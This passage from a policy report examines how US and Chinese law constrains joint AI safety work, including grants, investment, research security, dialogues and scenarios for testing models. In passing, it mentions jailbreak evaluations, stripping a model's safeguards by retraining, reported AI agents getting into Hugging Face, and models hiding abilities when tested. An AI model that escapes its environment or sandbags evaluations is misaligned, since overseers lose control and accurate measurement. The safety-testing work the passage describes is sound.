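The Treasury's rule covers a joint venture with a Chinese partner, wherever it is located and whether or not it makes a profit, if the American side knows or plans that it will do restricted work. If an American institute and a Chinese one set up a non-profit laboratory in Singapore to evaluate other people's models, the rule would probably not cover it. If the laboratory also trained its own model with more than 10^23 operations, the American side would probably have to report it. A research agreement that creates no new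 organisation is much less likely to count as a joint venture.

The rules also cover setting up operations in China to develop a restricted AI system, even if nobody buys shares, so a foundation could come under them by building its own laboratory there.

### Tax rules for a foundation's grants abroad

American tax law is stricter about foreign grants than the investment rules are, and strictest for private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. If a private foundation gives money to a foreign organisation without following the rules, the grant is a "taxable expenditure" and the foundation pays a tax of 20 percent of the amount. The tax rises to 100 percent if the foundation does not correct the mistake. A manager who knowingly approved the grant can owe tax too.

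A foundation can avoid this by establishing that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. It normally relies on written advice from a qualified tax adviser, who examines the recipient's founding documents, activities and finances. The adviser may look for support from a range of donors, which a young Beijing group with one foreign funder may not have. Grants to Chinese public universities are simpler, because the tax regulations treat agencies of foreign governments much like public charities if the grant is only for charitable purposes.

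The alternative is "expenditure responsibility", which works for almost any recipient, including a company. The foundation investigates the recipient before paying, then signs an agreement that limits the money to the stated charitable purpose and requires the recipient to return anything it misspends. The recipient reports on the spending each year, and the foundation reports the grant to the Internal Revenue Service. A recipient that is not a charity must keep the money in a separate fund. For a project filed under China's Overseas NGO Management Law, the Chinese partner must already keep separate books, so one set of accounts may largely satisfy both governments.

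Public charities, which raise money from many donors, are not subject to these taxes, but they must still control how a foreign recipient uses their money. Many follow the same steps anyway. All donors must also check the SDN list, because sanctions apply to gifts as well as purchases.

### The same $500,000 as a grant and as shares

Suppose a small Beijing start-up, registered as a company and not on any American list, builds AI agents that test whether other companies' models can hack into networks. It needs $500,000. An American foundation could offer a grant, or an American investment fund could buy shares.

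| | Grant from the foundation | Shares for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury rules now | Not covered | Probably reportable within 30 days |
| Treasury rules as proposed | Probably not covered | Banned |
| US tax law | Expenditure responsibility | No special rule |
| Chinese law | Effectively barred, because the recipient is a company | Normally allowed, subject to China's review of foreign investment |

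The United States would let Americans give this company money but may soon forbid them to invest in it. China generally allows the investment but not the gifts, so by spring the start-up might have no lawful way to take either kind of money. The foundation could not get around this by buying the shares itself, because China bans overseas NGOs from financing profit-making activities and the Treasury's rules would also apply.

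An American AI developer could still pay the start-up to test a model, because the developer would be buying a service, which is neither an investment nor a grant. It would have to check the export rules before handing over any private software, and the data rules before sharing users' conversations.

### Chinese limits on foreign investors

China also controls foreign money in AI companies. Its 2021 security review rules require foreign investors to apply for review before they take control of a Chinese business in fields such as important information technology and other key technologies. Control can mean holding more than half the shares or having enough influence over major decisions. A small stake with no special rights would not normally need a review, so the table treats the fund's purchase as allowed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require foreign investment in such services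 to follow the general laws on foreign investment, which limit foreign ownership of many internet services.

Manus dealt with the US and Chinese governments in turn. The trade publication Foreign Investment Watch (2025) reports that the venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in Manus in 2025, when it was still known as a Chinese start-up. The US Treasury began asking whether the deal fell under its rules. After Manus moved to Singapore, the department struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium. The October proposal would make such a move less useful, because it would treat a company as Chinese if its main business activities are in China, wherever its headquarters are.

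China responded more strongly, blocking Meta's purchase of Manus even though the company had already left China. The Chinese government apparently did not accept that a company stops being Chinese by relocating, and the US Treasury now proposes a similar approach for its own purposes. A Chinese safety start-up that moves to Singapore to find American investors can therefore expect questions from both governments, especially if its engineers stay in Beijing.

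Meta was buying the whole company, so the case is a poor guide to small investments. A foreign fund that bought 5 percent of a testing company would be much less likely to attract a review, although officials could still privately press the company to refuse the money.

### Conditions on federally funded research

American universities depend heavily on federal research money, and the agencies that provide it set their own conditions. These conditions affect whether a researcher who collaborates with China can get or keep a grant, but they do not make the collaboration illegal.

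NASA has the strictest condition. Since 2011 Congress has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company, and NASA applies this to Chinese universities too. NASA can make an exception only if it first consults the FBI and certifies that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The ban covers NASA-funded researchers even when no money passes between the two sides. It does not cover multilateral work, so a NASA-funded scientist can attend an international workshop where Chinese researchers speak, but cannot use the grant to write a paper with one of them. Few AI safety researchers have NASA money, though some who study the reliability of autonomous systems do.

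The Pentagon funds much more AI research. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act requires it to publish a list of foreign institutions that it believes have engaged in problematic conduct, such as improperly acquiring technology. The list includes China's National University of Defense Technology. This list is separate from the Entity List and does not restrict exports. Pentagon officials use it when they review applications for research money. They look at the researchers' links with foreign institutions and funders, and can reject a project or ask for changes before funding it.

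NSPM-33, a research security memorandum that President Trump signed in January 2021, told agencies across the government to make researchers disclose their jobs, affiliations and other sources of support, including foreign ones. It also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research security programmes, with training and checks on foreign travel. A 2022 law banned federal funding for people in "malign" foreign talent programmes, which are recruitment schemes with terms such as a requirement to hide the arrangement from an employer.

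Universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year to the Education Department. Those with money from the National Science Foundation must also report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries. A Chinese company that sponsored a modest safety workshop at Berkeley could easily exceed the $50,000 threshold.

### How a lawful project can cost a university its grant

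Suppose an American professor has a Pentagon grant to study how to make AI systems resist manipulation. She also writes a paper on the same subject with a colleague at a Chinese university on the Section 1286 list. They exchange only material they intend to publish, so the project qualifies for the published information or fundamental research exclusions and needs no export licence.

The Chinese university pays her travel costs for a month in Beijing and assigns a doctoral student to help her. She thinks of this as ordinary hospitality. On her next application, however, she probably has to disclose both the appointment, if she was given one, and the support. Several things can then go wrong:

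- If she discloses everything, Pentagon reviewers may decide that the connection is too risky and fund someone else, or ask her to end the collaboration first.
- If she leaves something out, the agency can stop the grant and demand money back. A knowingly false statement to the government is also a crime.
- If she charged part of the joint paper to the grant, the agency may ask why its money supported work with a listed institution.

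She could reduce the risk by asking the programme officer before the project starts, paying for her own travel and not using federal money for the joint paper. She would still have to make the required disclosures, because the forms cover all of a researcher's support, not just what the federal grant pays for. If her federal grant came from NASA, she would have to keep the two projects completely separate.

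Her university has more to lose than she does, because it may have hundreds of federal grants. It also gains little from one joint safety paper. This helps explain why administrators often refuse projects that export law allows.

### The science agreement

The 1979 US–China agreement on science and technology provides a framework for cooperation between the two governments' agencies. It lapsed in August 2024, and the governments renewed it that December for five years in a narrower form. American officials said it now covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

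Universities have never legally needed the agreement to do joint research, so its narrower scope does not make any paper on AI safety unlawful. But it leaves American agencies without a ready framework for joint projects with Chinese ministries on, say, testing models for biological risks, so the two governments would have to agree on one separately.

### The security case and the universities' objections

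Supporters of tighter conditions argue that taxpayers should not pay for research that helps the Chinese military. In 2024 the Republican majority on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party counted nearly 9,000 papers that had both Chinese co-authors and funding from the Pentagon or American intelligence agencies. Supporters add that collaborators also learn methods and gain contacts beyond what they publish. The Treasury worries about the same kind of benefit from investment.

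The number of papers does not show how much harm the work did, because anyone in China could read the published results. Supporters have a stronger argument about undisclosed ties, since an agency cannot judge a risk that an applicant conceals, and a researcher with a hidden Chinese contract may have promised the same work to two funders.

Most universities accept disclosure requirements but object to broad bans. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, took a similar position in a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation. The report recommended treating undisclosed foreign commitments mainly as a matter of research integrity. University groups also complain that agencies apply different standards and that researchers cannot tell in advance which collaborations will count against them.

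The critics' other main objection is that the rules frighten away talented people. In 2023 the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom said fear had made them consider leaving the country or avoiding federal grants. The survey followed years of prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative, several of which collapsed, so it does not measure the effect of the disclosure rules alone. The loss could be serious for AI safety, because researchers who speak Chinese and know both countries' laboratories are best placed to work with Chinese teams.

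Some members of Congress want to go much further. The House's version of the 2026 defence bill included the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people linked to hostile foreign entities. Joint papers from several years earlier could have counted. Hundreds of academics signed letters against the act, and Congress left it out of the final law. Related bills, including the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, had not become law by early December 2026. A later law could still penalise professors for joining a Chinese safety project now, so they may reasonably wait to see what Congress does.

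## What both legal systems still allow

Chinese and foreign researchers have kept working together as these rules accumulated. Most of their completed projects produced a publicly available document, which let them avoid most of the legal trouble.

### Collaborations that have gone ahead

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days to write a joint statement. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded the series in October 2023. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. Its funders include the Packard Foundation, an American foundation that gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000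 in 2026, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the London meeting took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. The participants warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states now have. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on leading models. Signing such a statement does not require explaining how an attack works, so it raises few questions under export law.

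The Shanghai meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, was legally harder to arrange than the London one, because a foreign non-profit normally needs a Chinese partner to file such an event with the police. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Safe AI Forum ran the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao also works. The institute would have been the obvious partner for the filing. Meeting abroad avoids the filing, though Chinese participants may need permission to travel. The group met in Venice, for example, in a building of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as Gardels describes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

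Singapore offers neutral ground for Chinese and foreign researchers. Its government held a first scientific exchange in April 2025, which produced the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. A second exchange on 18–19 May 2026 added a fourth area, preparing society for misuse and failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions. Singapore's digital agency ran the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the Singapore government presumably paid much of the cost.

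The contributors, who took part as individuals, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huawei, which is on the Entity List. For a companion report, AI developers supplied information on how they manage the risks of AI agents. US export law generally does not restrict such information if its owner intends to publish it. An Alibaba employee also contributed, in the month that Bloomberg reported that the company's researchers needed approval to go abroad. Evidently, either officials were granting some approvals or staff were contributing from within China.

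The International AI Safety Report uses no confidential material from its contributors' laboratories. Britain's science department led the 2024 interim edition, and 30 countries took part, including China and the United States. China Daily noted that the 2026 edition, which had a contributor from Concordia AI, highlighted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Foreign readers can therefore learn about Chinese practice from the report without interviewing engineers in China.

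Joint technical papers are more common than any of these meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and had kept that position since. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. The data end in 2022, before Zhipu and the Beijing Academy were listed, so they don't show how many researchers have since stopped collaborating. New projects continue to appear, such as AIR Net, an international research network on AI development and governance that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched in 2025.

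The US government has also tested Chinese models without a Chinese partner. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Standard jailbreaks produced harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. The department has an interest in showing that American models are better, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

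Model weights published in one country can also help the other in an emergency. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, cited reports that an open Zhipu model had helped to contain the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, in July 2026.

### Official talks since the 2026 summits

The American and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

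On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), schedules the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text uses "in November", and "AI" where the American text has "Super Intelligence", according to the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

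Bessent gave a little more detail in a November speech in New York. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release but made no commitment to slow development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not tell which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

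Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this changes the regulations in either country, so a university that needed a licence or a police filing before the summits still needs one.

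### Testing a published model at home

Suppose a laboratory at an American university wants to know whether an open-weight Zhipu model would help someone make a biological weapon. The legal status of each step is in italics. "With approval" covers licences, filings and registrations.

1. The laboratory downloads the weights. They are already public, so neither country's export rules stand in the way. *Allowed.*

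2. It runs the tests on its own computers. It may also retrain the model to strip out the safeguards, a test that the Singapore report recommends for open-weight models. *Allowed.* If the model explains how to produce a controlled pathogen, letting a Chinese postdoc read the answer could be a deemed export. *With approval.*

3. It warns Zhipu before publishing. Refusal rates are safe to send. Unpublished advice on how to retrain the model needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The export rules treat the reporting of a flaw to whoever must fix it separately, but a jailbreak fits that category badly. *Unclear* for the prompts that worked.

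4. It publishes the paper. *Allowed.* Any prompts it holds back stay subject to the EAR.

Publishing how the model fails is therefore legally simpler than privately telling the company that could fix it. For most findings this does little harm, because Zhipu can read the paper. But publishing a working method of getting weapons advice from the model is the worst option, so the laboratory may end up telling nobody.

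### A paper by American, Tsinghua and Zhipu authors

Suppose three researchers, one from each institution, want to publish a method for checking whether a developer trained a model on the data it says it used.

1. They plan the paper by video, keeping to published work and to ideas that they will put in it. *Allowed*, though the Chinese authors' employers may want to approve the project first.

2. The American decides which money to use. Her NASA grant cannot pay for a paper with Chinese co-authors. *Forbidden.* Most other federal grants carry no such ban, but she must disclose any support from the Chinese side. *Allowed.*

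3. She shares code. Code that the team writes for publication can go to both colleagues. *Allowed.* An older private program could probably go to Tsinghua without a licence but not to Zhipu, where she would need one. *With approval.*

4. They try the method on Zhipu's own training data. Beijing's list of important data mentions foundation model data, so sending the files abroad may require a security assessment. *With approval.* Zhipu could instead run the code in Beijing and send back the result. *Allowed*, if the result reveals none of the data.

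5. Zhipu reviews the draft. *Allowed* for its own contribution, *unclear* if the contract lets it block the whole paper.

6. They submit to NeurIPS. Neither institution appears to be on the SDN list. *Allowed*, although the boycott may still put off the Chinese authors.

The legal solution at step 4 weakens the research. The method is meant to let outsiders check what a developer did without taking its word for it, but here the American would be trusting Zhipu to run the code honestly. It would be better to demonstrate the method on a public model with public training data. That could show that the method works, but not that Zhipu's claims are true.

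### Foreign testers in Beijing

The hardest project is one in which a London foundation pays a British and an American researcher to spend a month in Beijing testing an unreleased model. In this example, the model's developer is not on any American list.

1. The foundation arranges the money. It cannot give a grant to the developer, which is a company. *Forbidden.* It can pay its own testers, but they will be working in the mainland, so it should find a public university to file the project as a temporary activity. *With approval.* If the foundation only reimburses independent researchers for their trip, the law does not make plain whether it is carrying out an activity in China. *Unclear.*

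2. The testers get visas that describe the work. The university or the developer has to write an accurate invitation. *With approval.*

3. They bring their tools. Published software raises no problem. *Allowed.* An unpublished American testing program probably needs no licence for this developer either, unless the American learns that the work will serve military intelligence. *Allowed*, with that exception.

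4. They test the model on the developer's computers. No technology leaves China at this stage. But the testers are learning unpublished things about a valuable model, which the Counterespionage Law may cover even if the company agrees. *Unclear.*

5. They report to London. Overall scores can go. *Allowed.* An undisclosed flaw in the developer's software cannot. *Forbidden.* A jailbreak falls somewhere between the two. *Unclear.* Detailed answers about pathogens may need a security assessment. *With approval.*

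6. They publish. The developer will probably ask for a confidentiality clause, which would cost the American the exclusion for fundamental research on whatever it covers. *Allowed* for what the developer agrees to release.

Most of these difficulties disappear if the testers stay in London and use the developer's API, but then they can't study the model's internal workings or retrain it. This matters little for testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but access to the internals is very important for studying whether it hides its abilities when it detects a test.

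### Activities under both systems

The table applies only if no one involved is on the SDN list or works for the military. Even then, data and secrecy rules can apply to an unusual file.

| Activity | Chinese law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published Chinese weights at home | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an unreleased model through an API | Allowed; unclear if the developer trained it on core data | Allowed, if the tester uploads nothing controlled |
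| Receiving unreleased weights from China | With approval | Allowed |
| Writing a paper with an unlisted university | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing a paper with Zhipu | Allowed, if it reveals no restricted technology | Allowed for material that the authors will publish |
| Giving private code or unpublished advice | Allowed | Usually allowed for unlisted bodies; with approval, normally refused, for listed ones |
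| Interviewing laboratory staff in China | Allowed on published work; unclear on the rest | Allowed |
| Holding a safety meeting in China | With approval, if a foreign non-profit runs it | Allowed |
| Paying a Chinese public university for research | With approval | Allowed, with tax checks for a foundation |
| Giving a charitable grant to a Chinese safety company | Forbidden in practice | Allowed, with tax checks |
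| Buying new private shares in a leading developer | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| Sending an undisclosed software flaw out of China to a third party | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Sharing unpublished pathogen test questions | Unclear; possibly with approval | With approval, if they contain controlled know-how |

Keeping the work public is the best protection under both systems. China's proposal exempts technology that is already public, and most American export rules don't cover published material. Unpublished material exposes both sides to legal risk, and export law treats it no better when a tester withholds a biology question for safety than when a company withholds a training recipe for profit.

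But publication is a limited defence. Publishing does not make it lawful under US law to provide services to an SDN or to support weapons work with published facts. In China, it did not protect TechInsights or the seismologist Youlin Chen, who had worked from public data. Research that touches on weapons or sanctions enforcement can be legally risky even when it is open.

Chinese restrictions depend mainly on the organisation and where it works, while American restrictions depend more on who receives the work and what they learn from it. A funder can therefore avoid many of the Chinese restrictions by moving the work abroad, but this does not help with the American ones if Zhipu still receives the code.

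### Are the safest subjects also lawful?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider the security risks of cooperation rather than its legality. They ask whether joint work in an area would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They find that, of four areas, verification research and writing shared protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than building shared infrastructure or developing evaluations.

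Both legal systems comfortably allow work on protocols, which include frameworks for managing risk, common definitions of an AI incident and reviews of published research. Most of this is too general to count as technology, and both governments have made or promised allowances for standards work. The two countries also have some common ground to build on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in early 2024, and Trump has since withdrawn one of the most important American ones, a Biden order, so the overlap may now be smaller.

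Researchers can agree on what an incident report should contain, but a Chinese engineer who sends a completed report abroad may be disclosing a software flaw or a secret. Similarly, they can agree on standards for protecting model weights, but sharing the details of a developer's own protections may carry the same risk. Bucknall and colleagues would limit joint work to high-level standards and keep each developer's measures confidential. The legal limits would be roughly the same.

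Verification is much harder to sort into permitted and restricted work. Research on mathematical methods for proving what a system will do, audits that outsiders can check, and watermarks for AI-generated content is lawful because it can be published. Checking how much computing power a developer has used can run into restrictions in both countries. Tools built into chips may require American know-how that cannot be shared with China without a licence, and counting chips in a Chinese data centre involves collecting the kind of information that Chinese law closely protects.

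The paper cites Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet scientists on verifying nuclear tests as an encouraging precedent. Both governments had agreed to that work, whereas Chen's research on the same subject had clearance only from the American side, as far as is known. So verification, which looks like the safest area for two states to work on together, may be one of the most dangerous for a private researcher acting without them. Until the governments agree on something to verify, outsiders can lawfully develop the methods on their own computers and publish them, but they should not test them on a Chinese data centre.

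For the two areas that the paper rates as harder, the law is sometimes more permissive than the security analysis. A Chinese laboratory can use evaluation software such as Inspect, which the British government's institute publishes, without a licence. Bucknall and colleagues worry about techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, because a rival can use them to improve its own, but US export law generally allows people to share such a technique once someone has posted it online. Because this rule depends on whether the information is public rather than on what it can be used for, a researcher who complies with it may still help a rival's army.

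Chinese and US concerns overlap only on shared computing power. An international computing cluster for safety research would let partners repeat each other's experiments, but US rules would require a licence for any large amount of advanced computing it provided to Chinese users.

### What the protection for open work leaves out

Most of the work that falls outside what both legal systems allow matters before a model is released or a flaw is fixed. It includes testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, and sharing undisclosed flaws, incident reports, unreleased weights and unpublished security advice.

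Both legal systems allow work on many of the Singapore report's priorities. Researchers anywhere can publish better ways to filter weapons material out of training data or permanently remove dangerous knowledge from an open model. Other priorities fit less easily within the law, including harder tests of hacking ability, experiments that measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. Publishing the hardest test questions spoils the test, and in biology it may also help an attacker.

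In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, describes cyber and biological misuse as the natural starting point for official talks. Xiao suggests that the governments agree on which infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. Scientists could draft both protocols without exchanging attack code, but neither government would learn from them whether the other's newest model can carry out the listed attacks.

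Secure test environments that keep the test data private may help with part of the problem, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of them. In principle, a foreign tester could run secret questions on a secret model, and each side would see only the score. The server's location would still matter under both countries' export rules, and the developer's own cloud in Singapore may again be the best place. No regulator in either country seems to have ruled on this arrangement, so the partners should ask both countries' regulators before building it.

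The new incident channel is the more realistic way to share undisclosed flaws. A government can choose to release information that it forbids its citizens to send abroad, and a warning from one government to the other would not put any individual researcher at risk. The channel would help with flaws that both governments want fixed, but neither is likely to report one that its own intelligence service is using.
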